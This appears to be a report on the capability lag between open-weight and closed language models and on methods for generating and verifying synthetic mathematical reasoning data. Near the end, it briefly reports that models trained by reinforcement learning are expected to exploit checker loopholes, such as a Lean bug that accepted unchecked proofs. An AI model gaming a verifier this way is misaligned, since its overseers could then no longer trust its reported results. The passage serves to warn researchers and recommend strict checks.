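In the newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, Raschka found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag at release shows no steady trend across earlier leaders. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

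Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Averaging over many days makes the figure depend less on when any one model was released.

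"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the samples. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright would raise the lag to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The margins of error are wide enough that the lenient standard might count it as level with Gemini 3 Pro.

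In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or 7 points, since the start of 2023. The increase to four months is weak evidence that they are falling further behind, because the choice of standard changes the estimate by two months.

Government agencies and other organizations have measured the lag in different ways. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and a later Chinese model, GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Barry's result along with one on visual reasoning. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks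 that models can finish, and *How far behind are open models* combines results from 17 benchmarks.

| Date | Source | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Broad index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five fields, some tests non-public | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Broad index | 4 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
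| 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Broad set, some tests non-public | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Sept 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Sept 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
| Oct 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Broad index | 3 months |

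To combine many benchmarks into one number, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A program finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and this 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

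### The lag is larger on private tests

DeepSeek's own published results put V4 Pro about two months behind the closed frontier, while CAISI found a lag of eight months using a list of tests it had committed to in advance. V4 Pro did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three public mathematics contests, scoring 97 percent to Opus's 92 on one of them. But it scored 44 percent to Opus's 60 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 46 percent to Opus's 63 on a largely private set of abstract puzzles.

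GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern two months later. CAISI found it level with the best closed models on contest mathematics, but on PortBench it scored 41.7 percent, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for GPT-5.5. Its mathematics scores were also 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. It is hard to tell from the contests which model is ahead, because every strong model now gets nearly all the questions right.

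*How far behind are open models* found the same split across 17 benchmarks, with the lag on private benchmarks almost twice the lag on public ones. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open one crossed each threshold. Some of the difference may be an artefact. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect private questions, and a badly configured host lowers the score. OpenAI also had access to part of the private benchmark FrontierMath, which could have inflated closed models' scores.

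A single model can look almost level with the frontier or clearly behind it, depending on the index. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives heavy weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On Epoch AI's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on a preliminary score. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was significantly worse at hacking than the latest closed models.

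There is also no agreement on whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each new era, open models take half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which they count as the first reliable agent. In the 17-benchmark comparison, however, the lag has grown since January 2025, when R1 came out. Three eras are too few to establish a rule, and Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can raise public scores by building environments that closely resemble the tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. AISI has better evidence that the lag is shrinking, at least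 for hacking, because it used its own tests throughout. Its estimate fell from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for the newest ones.

### What closed training data does to the scores

A model may score higher on public tests because its developer trained it specifically for them, because its training data contains the questions, or because it is better at that kind of work. Two 2025 studies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model, show how easily researchers can confuse these causes when they can't see the training data.

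In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained the model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and varied only the reward. Its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark, rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 points when only wrong answers were rewarded, and 21.4 points with random rewards. A random reward doesn't indicate which attempts were right, so the model can't have learned mathematics from it. Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models often gained nothing from the same treatment.

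According to the paper, training strengthened a tendency the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem by writing Python code, without running it, and its answers are more accurate when they include code. Training raised the share of answers containing code from 65 percent to over 90 percent, even with meaningless rewards. The training method limits how far each update can move the model, and the paper argues that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do.

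Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model had probably seen the test. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6 percent of the truncated questions correctly, although the missing text often contained information needed to solve them. It completed none of the questions published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random or wrong rewards did not.

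The completion test is strong evidence that MATH questions were in Qwen's training data. It doesn't prove that memorization caused the whole gain from random rewards, because a habit of writing code would also help most on familiar problems. Ettinger and colleagues point to another complication, an experiment in which correcting the prompt's format improved scores more than the reinforcement learning did.

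This problem affects every experiment that starts from Qwen, including much of the public work on training agents. Ettinger and colleagues released a version of Olmo 3 for reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, along with a set of problems checked against all the earlier training data, to give researchers a cleaner starting point.

### Open-data models against open-weight models

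Measuring what public data can support requires comparing models whose data is public with similar-sized models whose data isn't. *Olmo 3* has the best such comparison, which includes Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2, both with public data, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, for which only the weights are public.

The training compute estimates in the first row of the table use the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token and exclude post-training. The Qwen3 estimate is based on Ai2's statement that Olmo 3 trained on roughly a sixth as many tokens as Qwen3.

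| | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (open data) | K2-V2 70B (open data) | Qwen3 32B (open weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | 1.1 | 5.0 | about 7 |
| MATH | 96.2 | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| OMEGA (harder mathematics) | 53.4 | 46.1 | 47.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 79.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
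| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 |

Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen3 32B on three of the paper's four mathematics tests and on seven of its 16 tests overall. Before post-training, it used about a sixth as much training compute as Qwen3 32B. Open-data models improved greatly in one generation. Olmo 2, of the same size, had scored 0.9 percent on the 2025 AIME, and Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter open-data model, scored 0.1 percent, though neither is a reasoning model. Public data was therefore good enough to match a strong open-weight model in mathematics at this size.

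This result needs several qualifications. Qwen3 32B came out in spring 2025. By the time Olmo 3.1 came out in December, Alibaba had a newer 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 VL, which beat Olmo 3.1 on 11 of the 16 tests. Ai2 also chose the tests and used many of them while developing Olmo. More seriously, Olmo 3 learned much of its skill from the output of Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models, including Qwen3 32B itself, so we can't tell from this comparison how Olmo would have done if nobody had released strong open-weight models.

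Olmo trails Qwen3 most on graduate-level science, by 9.8 points. K2-V2, a larger model trained on about twice as many tokens, trails Qwen3 by only 3.3 points. Model size and the amount of training text probably matter more here than reasoning data, since many of the questions depend on knowing facts, but the two open-data models were also trained on different text.

None of the 16 tests involves an agent working through a long task, the kind of task for which public data is scarcest. Newer open projects that train agents, such as OpenThoughts-Agent and TMax, don't supply the missing evidence, because they start from Qwen models.

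No open-data model is close to the frontier in size, either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as K2-V2. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 66 × 10²⁴ operations, some 60 times as many as Olmo 3, though it labels the estimate speculative. Ai2 says training the original Olmo 3 Think 32B cost $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 21 extra days of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 used 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price per GPU-day. A group with budgets like these would fall behind the leading companies even if it had all their data.

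### How much is due to compute, staff and secrecy?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Most of an AI lab's compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs, so a lab with less compute also finds good methods more slowly.

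Companies with less compute can copy the leaders' innovations, but copying takes time. The essay supposes that a company learns everything about a new model on the day of its release and then needs three months to train its own. An open-weight developer with data as good as the leader's could then still be three months behind, which is the whole lag in Raschka's latest measurement.

But compute alone doesn't explain the scores well. In Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. Grok 4, a closed model released about six months earlier, scored 147.4 with around 86 times as many. The Grok estimate is speculative, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. The difference must come from better methods, better data and skill borrowed from other models, but we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

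Staff matter too. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Their pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living, according to the same essay. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the capability lag is due to differences in staff, and salaries are only a rough guide to talent.

The true lag is longer than the measured one because labs keep their unreleased models secret. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public didn't get a model of that class until June. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2 and GLM-5.2 at 21.4. Such delays aren't new; Cloutier and colleagues put GPT-4's release at 218 days after its training ended.

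### What the data experiments show

Arguments that data is a cause of the lag often start with DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2024. It scored 64.2 percent on GSM8K and 36.2 percent on MATH, while Minerva, Google's mathematical model from 2022, had scored 58.8 and 33.6 percent with 540 billion parameters. DeepSeek's large mathematical corpus was clearly part of the reason. But its model also began as a code model, and its mathematical training ran to 500 billion tokens, against 26 billion for Minerva. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the corpus contributed.

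A smaller experiment in the same DeepSeek paper isolates the effect of the data much better. A 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 11.5 on GSM8K and 8.9 on MATH after training on OpenWebMath, and 23.8 and 13.6 after training on DeepSeek's private corpus. Model size, training length and method were the same, so the difference comes from the corpus, although training went through OpenWebMath about 11 times and DeepSeek's larger corpus barely more than once. Private mathematical text therefore gave a real advantage in 2024. The largest public corpora are now bigger than DeepSeek's, so the experiment is little evidence of whether that advantage remains.

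In a September 2026 experiment, Mercor trained Qwen3.5 on 1,928 private, expert-written agent tasks. The model's success rate on the company's own benchmark rose by 11.2 points, which is far too much to be chance with 480 test tasks. The comparison was with the same model before this training, so the training caused the gain. But Mercor didn't train a second copy for as long on public tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on the tasks being private or written by experts. The public, machine-written tasks in TMax raised a small Qwen3.5 model's score by 9.1 points on a different test. The two gains aren't comparable, but the TMax result shows that a gain of about this size doesn't by itself prove that private data is better.

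If private data were the main cause of the lag, open-weight models should be closest to closed models where public material is plentiful. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, expects them to stay close in coding because GitHub is public and programs are easy to check. Contest mathematics fits this pattern, but open-weight models do badly on PortBench, a coding test. In the benchmark collection, the lag is widest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so we can't tell whether the subject or the secrecy of the questions explains it.

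Comparisons between student models, which are trained on a stronger model's answers, control for more than comparisons between companies. For example, OpenThinker and DeepSeek's own distilled models both start from Qwen2.5 weights. But OpenThinker's training data pairs public questions with answers from a stronger model, so this comparison doesn't test public data alone.

There is good evidence that better data improves a given model, but no evidence that supports an estimate of how much of the lag is due to data. Data probably accounts for little of the lag in mathematics by now, at least for models of moderate size that can learn from stronger ones, but it could account for much of the lag in agent work. The effects of data and compute are also hard to separate, because for most tasks a lab reportedly spends more on training with the task than on buying it.

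A direct test would be to train two copies of the same large model with equal amounts of reinforcement learning, one on private environments and the other on the best public ones. A leading lab could easily run this test but would have little reason to publish the result, and open developers can't run it because they don't have the private environments.

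## How is synthetic reasoning data made and checked?

Open developers can't train on data that companies keep private, but they can use models to generate more data, as the Olmo 3 and MegaMath teams did. The methods differ in how much new material the model has to produce. A model can rewrite text that people have published, write new solutions to existing problems, write both the problems and the solutions, or translate problems into a formal language and prove them in that language.

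Synthetic reasoning data needs checking however it is made, because models write incorrect mathematics as fluently as correct mathematics. Checking usually gets harder as the model invents more, because less human work is available to compare the result with.

### Rewriting web pages

The forum page with the pencil problem gives only a bare calculation. A model can improve it by stating the question in full and explaining why to multiply first and then divide. MegaMath (Zhou et al.) did this with language models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, which found questions and answers in web pages and then filled in or improved the steps between them. This produced 22.6 million samples, averaging about 300 tokens each.

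To compare prompts, they continued training a model with about a billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of each kind of text. The table gives the model's average scores on five core mathematics benchmarks and on a broader set.

| Training text | Core benchmarks | Broader set |
|---|---|---|
| FineMath's top-graded web pages | 28.3 | 19.6 |
| WebInstruct, an earlier set of extracted questions | 34.6 | 17.6 |
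| MegaMath questions, plain prompt | 39.2 | 19.5 |
| Prompt also asks for a very simple explanation | 41.3 | 19.2 |
| Prompt also insists on complete information | 48.8 | 23.6 |

The wording of the prompt alone made a difference of 9.6 points on the core benchmarks. On the broader set, the best prompt gained only 4.0 points over filtered web pages, and the other prompts gained nothing. Much of the core improvement probably came from making the training text look like the tests, which are mostly short questions with worked answers. The rewriting models also added steps that the web pages lacked, so the small model was partly learning from those models.

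Most of MegaMath's synthetic text, 50.3 billion tokens, consists of blocks that each contain a formula, its expected result and a short program to calculate it. A model writes these blocks from web pages. Zhou and colleagues screened out risky code, ran the remaining programs and kept the blocks whose code worked and gave the expected result.

Running the code catches arithmetic slips and broken programs, but it misses errors that affect both the program and the expected result. If a model misreads 27 classes as 24, it may write a program that prints 18 and also give 18 as the expected result, so the block passes. The blocks were still useful. When the small model answered the core benchmark questions by writing Python, it scored 28.1 after training on a mix that included the blocks and 19.5 after training on the same mix with ordinary code.

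### New solutions to known problems

If a problem has a known answer, a developer can have a model solve it many times and keep the solutions that reach that answer. Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) did this in *OpenMathInstruct-1* with the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. They had Mixtral, an open-weight model, write solutions that combine text with short Python programs.

With 128 attempts per problem, Mixtral solved 99.1 percent of the GSM8K problems at least once. On MATH, it solved 80.1 percent with 224 attempts per problem. Writing separate prompts for algebra, geometry and the other subjects did not change the MATH figure.

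Showing Mixtral the reference solution helped, but many of its programs then just printed the answer from that solution. For the pencil problem, such a program would be `print(16)`. An answer matcher accepts this because the answer is right, and Toshniwal and colleagues found too many variations to filter them all out, so they replaced the calculated numbers in the reference solution with letters. The pencil solution would become 18 × 24 = M and M ÷ 27 = N, which shows the method but leaves the calculation to the model. This raised the share of MATH problems solved to 85.9 percent. Using all the prompts together, with 896 attempts per problem, raised it to 93.0 percent.

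The finished dataset had 1.8 million solutions. A 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on part of it scored 50.7 percent on the MATH benchmark, close to the scores of the best models trained on GPT-4's output at the time.

### Why filtering favours easy problems

Let *p* be a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt. A correct solution then takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and the chance of getting at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies these formulas to the 224 attempts that Mixtral made at each MATH problem with a single prompt.

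| Success rate | Attempts per kept solution | Solutions kept from 224 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 90 | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 10 | 22 | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.2 | 20% |

A problem that the model solves 40 percent of the time ends up with 40 times as many solutions as one it solves 1 percent of the time. Toshniwal and colleagues corrected for this when they selected a smaller training set, by taking one solution from each problem in turn until they had enough, which worked better than choosing solutions at random. This method can't add solutions for the 522 MATH problems that Mixtral never solved.

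The solutions to hard problems are also less trustworthy. An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so it keeps faulty reasoning that reaches the right one. Suppose this happens in 1 percent of attempts. If the model also solves the problem soundly in 40 percent of attempts, only one kept solution in 41 is faulty. If it solves the problem soundly in 1 percent of attempts, half are faulty.

A stronger model's solutions are better training material. For OpenMathInstruct-2, the successor dataset, Toshniwal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B either on its own correct solutions or on the same number written by the 405-billion-parameter Llama for the same questions. The small model scored 30.1 percent on held-out MATH problems after training on its own solutions and 37.9 percent after training on the large model's. They suspect that the small model more often reached right answers through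 wrong reasoning.

That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in sets of at least 256,000 examples, up to 20 percent of the solutions could be wrong with little or no drop in performance. The large model probably also explains its steps better. Style clearly matters, since solutions averaging 237 tokens produced a score of 44.5, compared with 40.6 for solutions in Llama's usual format, which averaged 331.

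This tolerance for mistakes applies to supervised fine-tuning, where a bad solution is one example among many. A wrong reference answer does more damage in reinforcement learning, because the verifier marks every correct attempt at that problem wrong.

### New problems and majority votes

Most problems in OpenMathInstruct-2 are newly written, so they have no reference answers. Toshniwal and colleagues had a model solve each new problem 32 times and treated the most common answer as correct.

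Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a problem, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. The chance that at least three are right is

*P* = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each of five independent attempts has a 0.6 chance of being right, a majority vote is right about 68 percent of the time, a modest improvement on a single attempt. With 31 attempts, the vote is right about 87 percent of the time. If each attempt has only a 0.4 chance, the right answer gets a majority of five votes just 32 percent of the time. The right answer can still win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from each other.

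In practice the attempts aren't independent, because they come from the same model. If all five attempts follow the same reasoning on half the problems, the vote is right 64 percent of the time instead of 68. If they always follow the same reasoning, the vote is right 60 percent of the time, no better than a single attempt. Shared mistakes are also hard to spot, because the attempts can all agree on a wrong answer.

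OpenMathInstruct-2 worked well despite its imperfect answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.8 percent on MATH after fine-tuning on it, while Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same model scored 51.9. The comparison favours the public dataset because it was modelled on MATH's training problems, while Meta had built a general assistant. At 70 billion parameters, the lead on MATH shrank from 15.9 points to about 4, and on the 2024 AIME the model trained on public data solved four of 30 problems while Meta's solved six. Olmo 3.1 has since done far better on both tests.

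### A model trained to write questions

Imitating existing questions tends to produce similar ones. *Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes ScaleQuest, a method in which models write questions without being given examples. Chat models learn from conversations, so a model that receives only the marker that opens a user's turn can continue by writing what a user might ask.

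Ding and colleagues trained their question-writing models in two stages. They first fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on about 15,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, without solutions, so that the models would write a question and stop. They then generated 10,000 questions from each model, had another model revise each question to make it either more solvable or more difficult, and used preference tuning to train the question-writing models towards the revised versions.

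The two finished models wrote 2 million questions. Ding and colleagues removed the questions that were not in English (about a fifth), those that a model judged unsolvable, and some that were too easy. For each remaining question, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote five solutions, and a reward model, which scores answers for quality, picked the best. This left 1 million question-solution pairs.

ScaleQuest cost about $681 in computing, or less than a tenth of a cent per pair. DeepMath-103K cost $1.45 in model fees alone for each of its 95,000 filtered problems. But DeepMath-103K checked its answers by requiring three matching solutions, whereas ScaleQuest's reward model always picks one of five solutions, even if all five are wrong. Human raters gave a sample of ScaleQuest's questions 4.0 out of 5 for reasonableness, the same as NuminaMath and below MATH's 4.3.

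A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model averaged 58.4 on four benchmarks after training on ScaleQuest, compared with 46.9 after training on NuminaMath. Most of that lead came from the solutions. When Ding and colleagues had the model that wrote ScaleQuest's solutions write new ones for NuminaMath's questions, the NuminaMath score rose to 57.1. ScaleQuest's generated questions, which cost almost nothing, were therefore worth about 1.3 points more than NuminaMath's collected ones.

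### Making problems harder without breaking them

By 2025 researchers were generating much harder questions. *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.6 percent on the 2025 AIME after fine-tuning only on synthetic problems, although stronger models had written the training solutions.

A developer can also reward a question writer whenever another model fails to solve its questions. The trouble is that nobody can solve a question with missing information or a wrong reference answer, so the writer learns to produce broken questions. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, add a verifier to prevent this. The writer supplies both a problem and its answer. If the verifier rejects the pair, the reward is zero. If it accepts the pair, the reward is

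*R* = 1 − *a*

where *a* is the share of the solver's attempts that are correct.

Integrals suit this method because they are hard to solve but easy to check. To integrate (eˣ(2x + 1) − 1) / (2√x), for example, a solver has to see that the answer is √x(eˣ − 1), but the problem's writer can start from that answer and differentiate it, which is mechanical. Algebra software then confirms that the derivative matches the problem.

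Lai and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to both write and solve problems. Its score on a set of competition integrals rose from 28.8 to 51.0 percent after three rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing problems reached 38.8 percent. R-Zero, an earlier method without an independent verifier, peaked at 31.9 percent in its first round and then declined.

Few areas of mathematics have such a convenient check, so for general problems Lai and colleagues used a language model as the judge, after simple rules removed malformed questions and copies. In one example, the writer turned a question about the number of divisors of 6! into one about how many divisors of 10! are perfect squares. The solver's average score across several benchmarks rose from 56.8 to 69.0 percent, so an imperfect judge can still be useful.

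Such judges can miss faulty questions. In *CoDiQ*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to make a question harder, for up to eight rounds. They stop when the question gets easier or when a 32-billion-parameter judge can't confirm that it is solvable. Human evaluators found just over 82 percent of the resulting questions solvable, so nearly a fifth had passed the judge even though they were not. Letting the question-writing model reason for longer produced harder questions but made them less likely to be solvable.

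Toshniwal and colleagues saw the opposite error when models they used to find faulty reasoning also rejected sound solutions. In a manual check of 20 rejected solutions, only about 60 percent were wrong. Judges may also miss the same kinds of errors that the models they assess make. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that relying heavily on language models for scoring and filtering introduces biases specific to those models.

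### Formal proofs

A proof checker removes the need for a judge to assess the reasoning. Lean, the most popular one in this research, is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks that each proof establishes its statement. The claim that the school can share boxes of 24 pencils equally among 27 classes only if the number of boxes is a multiple of 9 looks like this in Lean:

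`theorem boxes (n : ℕ) (h : 27 ∣ 24 * n) : 9 ∣ n`

Here *n* is a natural number, *h* is the assumption that 27 divides 24*n*, and the part after the last colon is the conclusion. A model has to add a proof that the kernel accepts.

People have written relatively few such proofs. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has more than 255,000, according to *NanoProof* (2026). Most build general theory and look quite different from contest problems. Researchers therefore translate ordinary problems into Lean and have models prove them.

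Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, took most of their problems from NuminaMath and trained two models to translate them into Lean, usually keeping one translation from each model. They then had a model attempt 16 proofs of every statement, kept the proofs that Lean accepted, and trained the next model on them. After eight rounds they had proofs for more than 800,000 of their 1.64 million statements. The statements cover only about 880,000 distinct problems, because most problems appear in two translations.

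The main public sets appear below. The largest comes from *OProver* (2026), by the open research group M-A-P.

| Set | Statements | Checked proofs | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | not counted separately | over 255,000 | Written by people |
| Lean Workbook | 140,000 | 29,700 | Translated forum problems |
| Goedel-Pset-v1 | 1.64 million | over 800,000 | Translated NuminaMath and forum problems |
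| OProofs | 1.77 million | 6.86 million | Earlier public sets and newly translated web text |

OProofs includes statements from Lean Workbook and Goedel-Prover's set, so adding up the rows would count many statements twice. Most earlier sets kept only finished proofs, but OProofs also contains 280,000 repair examples, in which a model receives its failed proof with Lean's error messages and writes a better one.

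Some projects have reported larger numbers. Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, describe 8 million statements with proofs, made from about 870,000 problems, and promise to release them. *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) reports 4.7 million theorems generated from the intermediate states of Mathlib's proofs.

### What a proof checker misses

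The kernel checks that a proof establishes the Lean statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. Suppose a model translates the question about the smallest number of boxes as the claim that 9 is the smallest natural number *n* for which 27 divides 24*n*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 27 divides 0, so the claim is false. The translation should have required *n* to be positive.

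False statements waste computing power because there is no proof to find. Xin and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of their translated statements were false even after filtering. They had their model try to prove each statement and its negation at the same time, and stopped when either attempt succeeded. They added both kinds of proof to the training data.

Statements with contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything can be proved from a contradiction and the kernel will accept the proof. In one example from DeepSeek, a trigonometry problem included the assumption that the square of every complex number is −1. Xin and colleagues asked the model to prove "false" from each statement's assumptions alone, and discarded the statement if it succeeded. This test finds only the contradictions that the model can prove.

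A translation can also be true and provable but mean something different from the original. Lin and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter language model to check that each statement kept the meaning of its problem, so even formal data depends on a model's judgment here. They first thought their prover had solved eight problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, but one turned out to be mistranslated.

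Mistakes of this kind are common even in benchmarks. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. Many of these may be harmless, and some concern the same problem in different versions, but 398 came with machine-checked evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Automatically translated training sets probably contain more faults, because nobody can review millions of statements by hand.

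The software around the kernel can fail too. Before version 4.20, a bug in Lean let one command report success even when the kernel had not checked a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. They expect models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such loophole that earns a reward, and recommend using the strictest available checks during training.

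Small models trained on formal data can still perform well. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 800,000 checked examples. Given 32 attempts per problem, it proved 86.1 percent of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of school and contest mathematics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 167 times as large, proved 82.4 percent with the same number of attempts.

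There is still little data on harder mathematics. Like answer matching, proof checking keeps only solutions that the current model can produce at least occasionally. About 76 percent of OProofs is at high-school level or below, and less than 5 percent is at graduate level. The 32-billion-parameter prover trained on OProofs proved 93.3 percent of miniF2F's test problems but only 11.3 percent of PutnamBench.

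## What do public datasets gain from copying the reasoning of stronger models?

When a developer's own model can't solve the hardest problems, the simplest remedy is to collect solutions from a stronger model. This became much easier when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025.

### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

OpenAI's o1 had started the trend for reasoning models a few months earlier, but it hid its reasoning steps, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes. DeepSeek's R1 showed all of its steps, and DeepSeek released the model's weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The company also changed the terms of its paid service so that customers could train other models on R1's output.

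The visible reasoning steps matter a lot for training. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 12,000 traces averaging about 11,600 tokens. Removing the self-reflection, which they identified by words such as "wait", cut the traces to about 330 tokens and lowered the model's average score on four benchmarks from 51.4 to 26.3. Final answers from o1, without the reasoning behind them, would have been much poorer training data.

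DeepSeek showed the effect of training on R1's traces by fine-tuning six smaller models on about 800,000 samples. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that about 395,000 of these are mathematics and 211,000 are code. Most of the rest are general requests, such as creative writing. DeepSeek discarded reasoning traces that reached wrong answers, mixed languages or had long paragraphs.

DeepSeek described this dataset but did not publish it with the models (Fortune, 2025). The journal version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), links to data samples from this stage and from reinforcement learning. By the time it came out in September 2025, open developers had built their own substitutes.

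The traces were cheap to replace. DeepSeek's samples average about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total, which cost about $9,400 to generate at the launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens. A developer would also have to pay for rejected answers and find several hundred thousand good questions. Those cost far more, judging by what He and colleagues spent on filtering DeepMath-103K.

### Rebuilding the dataset

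Within days, Bespoke Labs, a data company, published a small substitute called *Bespoke-Stratos*. It used the method behind Sky-T1, an earlier dataset from Berkeley, with R1 as the teacher. Generating the 17,000 examples took an hour and a half. Sky-T1's answer matcher often failed to find the final answer in a solution, so it kept only 25 percent of correct solutions. Replacing the matcher with GPT-4o-mini raised this to 73 percent.

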